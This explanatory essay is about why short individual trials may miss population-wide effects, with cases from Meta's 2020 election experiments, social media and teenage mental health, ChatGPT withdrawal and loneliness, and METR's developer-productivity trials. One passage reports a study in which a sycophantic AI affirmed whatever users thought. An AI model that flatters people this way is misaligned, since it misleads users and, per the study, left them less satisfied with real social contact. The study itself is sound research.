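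The collaboration also produced studies that cover nearly the whole user base, but these are descriptive. One study, summarized by Iyer, followed political news among 208 million US adults on Facebook. Liberals and conservatives differed more in the news they saw than in the news their connections made available to them, and more still in what they clicked on or shared. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated networks of accounts with false identities reached at least 37 million US Facebook users, 15% of the platform's active adults. These studies measure exposure across a country, but they cannot show its effects because they have no similar country without Facebook for comparison.

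### The 63 "break glass" measures

Meta also changed the background conditions of the feed experiments while they were running. Around the election, it made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of these measures in a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users viewed links to news sites. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The feed experiment ran until 23 December, so its last seven weeks fell in this period.

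Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that temporary measures in place during the experiment may explain a considerable part of this difference, because the control group may have had an unusually strict version of the algorithm. The result therefore may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

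A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. If the measures reduced the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 78 units. If the measures applied only in the last seven of the 13 weeks, it would have shown about 68. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been 22% in the first case and 32% in the second, rather than 41%.

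The 24% is uncertain because it comes from comparing one period with others, without a control group, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed at the election, such as people turning to established outlets for the results. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with two or more reports of misinformation. Meta has not published when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

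The original team had already written in their paper that the results might have differed under another ranking system. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). Meta described the dispute as a normal part of research. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, which had published the paper, saw no need for a correction at the time. But he ran an editorial about the concerns because another election was close and people were citing the paper.

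The argument continued in 2025. Two members of the academic team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over access to data, but rejected the charge that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that the team relied on Meta's classifiers, which outsiders cannot easily check, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

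Because users were randomly assigned and both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, the experiment correctly compares a chronological feed with the algorithm Meta was running at the time, even with the measures in place. But many readers had in mind a comparison with Meta's ordinary algorithm. If the ordinary algorithm polarizes people and the temporary version did so less, the null result on polarization is weaker evidence about the ordinary algorithm.

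The other experiments are less exposed to this problem. In the reshares and like-minded experiments, both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures applied to both. The ad and deactivation experiments ended at the election, before most of the period in which Bagchi and colleagues found the drop.

The measures also changed the whole platform at once, which none of the five experiments did. Any calming effect on the country would have reached both groups and cancelled out when they were compared. As far as the published studies show, Meta kept no comparable towns or networks on the old rules, so nobody can now measure that effect with much confidence.

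### From individual nulls to a polarized country

Meta presented the first results as good news. Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the results added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. In *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Hendrix and Barrett (2024) warn against letting Meta spin studies it sponsors.

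The academics were more careful, but they also thought the results should change the debate. Nyhan and colleagues write that their findings challenge popular accounts that blame online echo chambers for American democracy's problems. Allcott and colleagues hope their results can "inform and constrain" the discussion.

A common theory is that Facebook polarizes people through what each of them reads there. If that were the main route, and the effect faded within weeks of leaving, the deactivation experiment should have found it, because its smaller group had several thousand people and it could detect effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Anyone who still believes that Facebook polarized the country has to attribute most of the harm to spillovers, or to changes that build up over years and persist through a few weeks off the platform. Defenders of the experiments can fairly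 ask for evidence of either explanation.

Spillovers as large as those estimated in the voting experiments, on the same platform, would be enough to turn a negligible effect on polarization into a politically important one. In those experiments, the estimated total effect was 3 to 5.7 times the direct one. If polarization spread in the same proportions, an individual effect of 0.031 standard deviations would become a population effect of 0.09 to 0.18, equal to roughly four to eight years of the long-term growth in affective polarization. But nobody has shown that dislike of the other party spreads between friends as turnout does, and the 0.031 may itself be due to chance.

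Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and argue that polarization is a collective outcome, which arises from how people deal with each other and can't exist in one person alone. Consider a Democrat whose view of Republicans depends partly on how Republicans behave. If Facebook makes Republicans more hostile, this Democrat will like them less, with or without an account. Leaving Facebook for five weeks changes what the Democrat reads there, but not the Republicans at work, the speeches of politicians who have learned that hostility gets attention, or the friendships that have already ended. A trial can therefore find that quitting has no effect on the Democrat's dislike, even if a survey measures that dislike accurately.

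Their second objection is that taking a platform away from long-time users may not reverse the effects of years of use. For both reasons, they expect individual trials to mostly underestimate effects, though they accept that overestimates are possible. This explains how a large collective effect could exist despite the null results, but it is not evidence that one does. The results would look about the same whether Facebook had polarized the country through its newspapers and politicians or had hardly affected it.

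Munger argues that Facebook and Instagram change so fast that knowledge about them soon goes out of date, which would be a problem even if there were no spillovers. The experiment with Instagram's chronological feed, for instance, took place before Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 to compete with TikTok. Nobody can repeat the study on the old version, and Meta is unlikely to agree to a new one. Munger particularly objects to the word "constrain" and asks what people were saying before the experiments that they can't say now.

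The experiments answered a narrow question. In 2019, someone could reasonably have predicted that switching to a chronological feed would make a typical user noticeably less partisan within three months. The experiments made that prediction hard to defend for Facebook as it was in late 2020. This finding was useful because switching to a chronological feed was a popular policy proposal.

Later experiments on X show why the result may not extend to other platforms or treatments. During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Affective polarization changed within ten days. This treatment was much more specific than a switch to a chronological feed, and it didn't require the platform's help. In another experiment, X's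 algorithm shifted political opinions to the right among people who switched to it from a chronological feed, but switching it off had no detectable effect (PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). Both studies assigned individuals to treatments, so they too measure individual effects. They suggest that the null results from 2020 are not a general rule even for individual effects.

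Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have for years assigned clusters of connected users in their own product tests, while the 2020 collaboration assigned individuals. A clustered version of the chronological-feed experiment would have changed the feeds of participants and their friends together, capturing much of the influence that passes between friends. It would still have missed effects that spread through national news outlets and campaigns, because those reach every cluster.

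## Social media and teenage mental health: quitting alone or together

Since about 2012, more American teenagers have reported depression and distress, and more have harmed themselves or died by suicide. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt attribute much of this decline in mental health to smartphones and social media, which teenagers took up in large numbers over the same period. Critics point to trials in which people quit social media and felt only slightly better. They argue that quitting should help far more if social media were the main cause, so other factors must explain most of the decline.

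Felton distinguished individual from population effects to answer this objection. Felton doesn't endorse the claim about social media but argues that the trials test it poorly, because they measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, while the claim is about a generation that joined together and stayed for years.

### How much quitting improves mood

Researchers disagree about whether quitting social media helps. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and concluded that the effect on mental health was not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that Ferguson had ignored how long each intervention lasted, and concluded from the same studies that the interventions do help. Petrova's *Taking a break from social media does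 not improve mental health* (2026), a newer review, found that giving up social media entirely makes people feel neither better nor worse.

The largest experiments on the question are the Facebook and Instagram deactivations before the 2020 election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the three answers into one index. Five extra weeks off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and five extra weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance, but the Instagram result did not meet the researchers' significance threshold once they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

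These are small changes. Averaged across the three questions and both platforms, the improvement was about the same as if 3.8% of people had said they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

Young women may have gained the most from leaving Instagram. Those aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. They also recruited only adults, so the experiments include almost none of the teenagers the dispute is about.

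Participants who left Instagram moved all the time they freed up to other apps, and those who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. The Instagram estimate therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, so it would not capture a harm that all these apps share.

Ferguson told Reason (2025) that the six weeks before a presidential election reveal very little about everyday use of social media. Allcott and colleagues found no sign that the election explained their result, since the benefit was not significantly larger for people more involved in politics.

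Allcott and colleagues compared the effect with the national trend. Between 2008 and 2022, a similar measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17% as large. Instagram alone could account for half of the worsening only if its population effect were about three times the effect in the trial. They warn that the trial cannot show how much of the trend Instagram caused, because the whole country adopting it over 15 years could have had a very different effect from one person leaving it for five weeks.

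### Quitting does not reverse joining

For a 16-year-old who joined social media at 14, the claim that social media harms teenagers is about the difference between two years of use and none. A typical trial instead measures the difference between three more weeks of use and three weeks off, after both groups have already used social media for two years. If those two years did lasting damage, both groups have it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

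Felton gives the example of a girl, Alice, who has used social media heavily since she was young and now constantly compares herself with classmates and influencers. Three weeks off may do little to break that habit, even though a new user might pick it up in that time. Three years off might help more, but the benefit could also fade as she got used to life without social media. A short trial therefore does not always underestimate the effect of a long break.

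Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term hysteresis for cases where removing a cause does not undo its effect. Their example is the language-learning app Duolingo. If researchers asked a random half of its long-time users to stop for a week, both halves would still speak their new languages about equally well at the end. Someone who took this as a measure of Duolingo's effect would conclude that it teaches almost nothing. The error is largest for anything people learn quickly and forget slowly.

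A short trial can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while most of the health benefits come much later. A two-week trial would therefore make quitting look harmful.

Social media may have done harm that quitting doesn't reverse (hysteresis), but that possibility isn't evidence that it did. We know Duolingo works because teachers can test people before they start and again a year later. A comparable study of social media would measure people's mental health as they join and again later.

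If the harm persists after people quit, which is called hysteresis, a policy that keeps social media away from children who have never used it would do more good than one that takes it away from 16-year-olds who have used it for years.

### How other people's use affects someone who quits

Felton describes four ways in which social media could keep affecting Alice after she quits. Her friends may show posts to her on their phones, so she keeps comparing herself with the people in them. If social media makes her friends anxious, she may become anxious too, for example because they spend their time together going over their worries.

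Third, she may be left out. If her friends make plans and share jokes online, she misses both, and if they rarely meet in person any more, she can't make up for it offline. The last route is through institutions, such as news outlets that publish more bad news because it spreads well on social media. Institutions can also adapt in helpful ways, as when public pressure makes platforms remove harmful posts.

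Alice still suffers part of the harm she had before, through shared posts and anxious friends. Being left out is a new harm, which she suffers only because she quit while her friends did not. If that harm is large enough, a trial will find that quitting makes people unhappier, even if the whole group would be happier without social media. A trial that took entire schools off social media could measure all these effects except the institutional ones, provided that most of a teenager's friends attend the same school. Measuring those would require a large part of a country to quit.

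### What students would pay for everyone to quit

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use social media partly to avoid being left out. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told students that they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. Answering honestly was the best strategy, because a student who asked for too much could miss a worthwhile offer and one who asked for too little could be underpaid.

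The students also put a value on two other situations, one in which the researchers asked the other participants at their university to quit too, and one in which all participants quit together. The table shows the average answers of current users.

| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Student needs $55 | Student needs $47 |
| The student, while others are asked to quit too | Student needs $39 | Student needs $37 |
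| All participants at the university | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning that people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer it didn't exist. Residents were in the same position in the made-up town where using the technology raised a resident's score by 1 point and a ban raised everyone's by 2.

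Non-users provide the most direct evidence of a spillover, because they have no account to give up. Among them, 83% would pay something to have TikTok switched off at their university, and 56% would do the same for Instagram. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of students preferred a world without it.

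Users disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it at their university, but the average is still negative because some of them dislike it strongly. The answers also depend on the question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone at their university quit for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

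The experiment measured what students want, not their mental health. A student might pay for a TikTok-free month because the app is distracting, even if it doesn't make them depressed. But the results show that individual and collective trials can give answers with opposite signs for the same people and app.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook's early rollout allows a comparison that does measure mental health. The site opened to Harvard students in February 2004, then to one college after another, and to the public in September 2006. At first, only people with an email address from a participating college could join, and about 85% of students at those colleges had an account by September 2005.

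*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook opened to 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that gained Facebook with colleges whose access did not change over the same period. This is closer to the claim about teenagers than the quitting trials are, because the students were joining Facebook, nearly everyone around them joined too, and some had been on it for several semesters.

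Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the estimate averages over users and non-users, as an estimate of a population effect should.

The effect was larger for students who lived off campus and for those with credit card debt. The researchers suggest that these students were more likely to feel worse off when they compared themselves with others. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. They may have taken party photos on Facebook as typical of student life.

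The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is open to doubt here because Facebook opened first at more selective colleges, whose students were wealthier and already had worse mental health. The estimate would be wrong if mental health at those colleges was getting worse faster for some other reason. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, and this comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow the same trend.

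Felton argues that if other people's use matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than similar studies of individuals. The college estimate is about 40% larger than the 0.060 estimated for leaving Facebook in 2020. But the studies are 15 years apart and used different questions and age groups, so the gap is weak evidence of the spillover's size. In 2004, Facebook also had no news feed, and students used it on a computer. Braghieri and colleagues think algorithms and smartphones may have made the harm worse since then, though they can't show this with their data.

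They also estimate, under assumptions they describe as relatively strong, that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. If that figure is right, other causes, possibly including later platforms, account for the rest.

### Quitting with the household in Indonesia

A working paper by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani reports a trial in Indonesia that directly compared quitting social media alone with quitting alongside others. Felton cites it as suggestive evidence that the effect per person is larger when people quit together. The trial is almost certainly the study of 1,502 people that the Indonesian research institute SMRC announced in March 2026. The designs match, the institute bears Mujani's name, and Yaputra's *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (2026) identifies Irvani as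 its executive director.

SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* ("The Effect of Social Media on Mental Health") describes the trial. Interviewers in 30 provincial capitals recruited one adult per household who used social media daily or nearly daily. They randomly assigned 399 people to quit for a month, 701 to quit together with any adults in their household who were willing, and 402 to carry on as usual. Participants who quit installed an app that blocked social media. About 94% of the sample answered a second survey a month later.

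The table shows how much each group changed compared with the people who carried on. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Positive feelings | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

SMRC concludes that quitting social media with one's household has broader benefits than quitting alone. Sleep, anxiety and overall well-being improved significantly for people who quit with their household, but only sleep improved significantly for those who quit alone. The gain in overall well-being was twice as large for people who quit with their household, though depression fell more among those who quit alone.

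That conclusion goes further than the results allow. The household group was nearly twice as large, so an effect of the same size would more easily reach significance there. The relevant test would compare the two quitting groups with each other, and SMRC does not report that comparison. With 366 and 660 people answering the second survey, a simple comparison would need a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations to reach significance, which is twice the entire effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Adjusting for the answers to the first survey would reduce the required difference somewhat.

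Felton reports that only about 33% of the other household members in each group complied, so the trial mostly measured the effect of asking a household to quit. If the extra 0.8 points of well-being came from the third who did quit, and the benefit grew in proportion, full compliance would add 2.4 points, with three times the uncertainty. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the researchers paid the household members who took part, and the extra money could have improved those families' mood.

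A household is also the wrong group for studying teenagers. Adults who live together may affect each other's sleep and evenings, but a teenager who quits social media is more likely to feel left out by classmates than by family. A trial with whole schools would be a better test, if researchers could persuade enough students to stay off it.

### The sceptics and other causes

Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are prominent sceptics of the claim that social media caused most of the decline in teenage mental health. Besides the trials, sceptics cite large surveys of teenagers, in which Orben and Przybylski found only a small correlation between time spent on digital technology and well-being.

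Felton replies that surveys have the same problem as the trials. Both sides have used Monitoring the Future, a survey of many students at each sampled school. It doesn't record how long students have been on social media, and the public data don't show which students attend the same school. Comparing heavy and light users in such data misses any harm that a whole school shares. Correlational estimates can also differ from experimental ones in unpredictable directions, as Allcott and colleagues found when they applied standard correlational methods to their own data. This weakens survey evidence of large harms as much as survey evidence of small ones.

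Some of the sceptics would not defend the trials as a test of society-wide effects. Orben co-wrote the paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, which argues that individual trials are likely to underestimate these effects. A person can consistently think that the trials are a weak test and that the case against social media is still unproven.

Sceptics also argue that other causes could explain the decline. Felton accepts that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers' mental health. Haidt also blames overprotective parents and a lack of free play. Twenge has examined and rejected 13 alternative explanations, but causes that unfold over many years, such as economic decline, are hard to rule out because nobody knows when their effects should appear.

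Dividing the decline into shares may not make sense. Suppose overprotection alone would lower teenagers' average score by 1 point and social media alone would do the same, but together they lower it by 4, because children kept indoors spend more time online. Removing either cause would then undo 3 of the 4 points, so each would account for 75% of the decline, and the shares would add up to 150%. According to Felton, researchers have no established method for attributing a national trend like this to its causes.

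### School phone bans and national age limits

Governments and schools are now limiting social media use among whole groups of teenagers. Some schools have banned phones, and Australia and Indonesia have introduced national age limits for social media. Researchers can compare these schools and countries with others that have no such rules.

Phone bans are the weaker test because students can still use social media after school. If students' mood doesn't change after a ban, social media may be harmless, or students may be using it in the evening instead. Schools that adopt bans may also differ from those that don't. A school might ban phones because its students are already struggling, or it might introduce counselling at the same time.

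National age limits are closer to the study Felton would like to see. They are meant to stop children from joining, they last for years, and they apply to everyone of the same age. But some spillovers remain, because younger teenagers still have older siblings and friends who use social media, and some of them will get around the rules.

With only one country affected, it is also hard to know what would have happened without the law. Researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the affected one before the law. But mental health changes from year to year anyway. Among young American adults, distress rose by an average of about 0.026 standard deviations a year between 2008 and 2022. A benefit as large as that of leaving Facebook in 2020 would offset only a little over two years of such a trend, so a small error in the comparison could hide the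 benefit.

Australia's age limit of 16 took effect in December 2025, and we can learn little from its first year about growing up without social media. Many of the teenagers it affected had already used social media for years, and lasting effects of that use could hide the benefit of stopping. Children who had not yet joined are a better test, but those who were 12 when the law took effect will not all have turned 16 until the end of 2029.

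## Taking AI away from people who already use it

The Facebook deactivations were withdrawal trials, which take a technology away from people who already use it. Researchers now run such trials with AI assistants, partly because people who have never used one are getting hard to find. One recent trial measured loneliness and social contact. Another measured how long programmers take to finish their work, but some would not give up AI for even half of their tasks, which caused problems for the trial.

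### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day, and paid both groups at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

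Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
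| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness is small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th.

Mood and general well-being did not detectably change, but the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In the follow-up survey, mood was 0.076 standard deviations better in the two-week group, slightly more than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook. Only 442 people answered, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.22. The estimate for working time is also imprecise, and it measures hours rather than output. Someone who writes two reports a day with ChatGPT and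 one without it may work the same hours either way.

By the follow-up, everyone had been free to use AI again for two weeks, yet the gap in loneliness was at least as large as before. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, which may explain why the gap persisted. However, the records of the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage showed no significant difference in use.

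Drop-out makes the follow-up harder to trust, because about 76% of the two-week group answered it, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If busy, sociable people were the most likely to leave, the one-day group would look lonelier than it was, and abstaining would look more helpful. Drop-out alone could produce the whole gap only if the extra people missing from the one-day group were more than a standard deviation less lonely than those who stayed. That is unlikely, but a much smaller difference could make the main result, which had a p-value of 0.028, indistinguishable from chance. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for drop-out during the trial and got similar estimates.

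Participants also knew they had given up AI. Someone who expects to become more sociable without it may report more social contact or try to have more, and either would raise the estimate.

### Trials that give people a chatbot

Most earlier experiments on chatbots and well-being assigned people to use a chatbot rather than to stop using one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial, in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether each person typed or spoke, and what they talked about.

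On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused either change. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how long to chat, and loneliness may have led them to chat longer.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. After three weeks they found no significant overall effect on social health, though a trial this small would miss an effect of the size Zhao and colleagues reported.

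*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in which people discussed personal dilemmas with an AI for three weeks. Some used a sycophantic version, which affirmed whatever they thought, and others used a neutral one. The sycophantic version left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. This comparison isolates the effect of sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether either version was better or worse than having no AI.

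A chatbot's effect on loneliness probably depends on what it replaces, which may explain why these results may seem to conflict with the withdrawal trial. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and another in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. Five or ten assigned minutes of chat may replace some television. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help, and only a trial with established users can detect that.

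Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though their daily minutes of use made no difference. Still, giving up AI is not the reverse of adopting it because of hysteresis, as with social media.

### Friends and colleagues outside the trial

Some participants who gave up AI asked other people for help instead, such as relatives for recipes or colleagues for help working through ideas. In the final survey, 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers (roughly 20 people) mentioned turning to people in place of AI, and 18.8% described seeking more contact in general.

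The trial therefore also affected the people participants turned to instead of AI. A father whose daughter phones for a recipe may feel less lonely, while a colleague may resent repeated interruptions. Zhao and colleagues did not survey these people, so their estimate leaves out both the benefit and the harm.

The trial's estimate also leaves out a possible harm to the participants themselves. If people now take their questions to ChatGPT, a typical user asks other people fewer questions and gets fewer from them. A user who quits alone would go back to asking others, but would still get fewer questions because their friends still have ChatGPT. Both groups in the trial were missing those incoming questions, so comparing the groups cannot measure any resulting harm.

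Suppose each person who quits using AI starts one extra conversation a week. In a trial, the quitter's friends have time for it, so quitters have one more conversation a week than the control group. If everyone quits, each person starts one extra conversation and, on average, receives one, for a total of two. The population effect on contact would then be twice the individual effect.

The effect could also shrink, because people's own work might take longer without AI, leaving them less time to help others. If people turned down half of the requests for help, each person would have one extra conversation, the same as in the trial. And if everyone who agreed to help cancelled a conversation with somebody else to make time, total contact would not rise at all. The trial would still show a gain of one conversation, because the researchers would not be tracking the person whose conversation was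 cancelled.

The quality of the help might change too. A friend who still has ChatGPT can ask it and pass on the answer. If nobody had AI, people would need to find someone who knew the answer, and a few knowledgeable colleagues might have to answer everyone's questions.

Two weeks is also a short time for social habits to change. The gap between the groups in daily social interactions was still widening when the trial ended, so even the individual effect may not have levelled off. A small individual effect on loneliness is therefore compatible with either a larger population effect or no population effect.

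### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, randomized tasks instead of people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. They completed 246 tasks.

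Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and people who knew their code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing beyond those conditions. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is a good reason to run trials and not just ask users.

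METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results but called them unreliable. In the table, a negative number means AI saved time.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
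|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates are null results, even though many programmers were becoming unwilling to work without AI at the time. Someone who saw only these estimates might conclude that AI made little difference to programmers.

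Programmers' unwillingness to work without AI is the main problem with the data. According to METR (2026), a growing share refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay probably contributed. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, for fear of having to do them by hand.

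Some programmers also didn't finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

### How missing tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. If the programmer submits every task, the trial measures the true average saving of 35%.

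Now suppose the programmer withholds four fifths of the tasks on which AI saves 60%. The trial then includes 50 tasks on which AI saves one hour each and ten on which it saves six hours each, for a total of 110 hours saved out of 600, or about 18%. The coin toss still makes a fair comparison, but only for the tasks the programmer was willing to risk doing without AI. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the 18% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct for the withheld tasks.

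Better AI could even make the measured effect fall. Suppose that a year later AI saves 80% on the second kind of task, and the programmer, who now hates doing such tasks by hand, withholds nine tenths of them from the trial. The true average saving rises from 35% to 45%, while the measured saving drops from about 18% to 16%. A series of such trials would seem to show AI becoming less useful.

The bias in METR's data is probably smaller than in this example. The 30% to 50% is a share of programmers, not of tasks, and METR judged that selection affected a minority of both. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save them a lot of time. Withheld tasks would matter if they followed the same pattern, but the data cover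 only tasks that programmers submitted.

The trial of ChatGPT users selected participants similarly, admitting only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary, or about $560 a week for someone earning $100,000 a year. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely, an AI model estimated the salaries, and employers, not workers, capture the value of the tools. Still, many of these workers would presumably have turned down $40 a week.

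A trial that asks people to stop using AI can underestimate its harm if the users it harms most refuse to take part. Suppose a tenth of users depend heavily on AI and would be 0.6 standard deviations less lonely without it, while the rest would improve by 0.04. The average improvement across all users would be about 0.10, but if the dependent users all refused, the trial would measure only 0.04. The bias could also run the other way, if the people AI helps most are the ones who refuse.

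METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. It randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

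Fixing the task prevents participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand, and giving everyone AI removes their main reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot then estimates a different effect, the advantage of a newer model over an older one, which provides little evidence about a world without either.

Researchers can also study a workplace that already uses AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

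Even with complete data, a trial that randomizes tasks would miss some of the effect on a profession. On the projects METR studied, another programmer usually reviews new code before it is merged. METR recorded the writer's hours but not the reviewer's. If AI lets everyone write code faster, extra reviewing by other people may offset some of the time saved.

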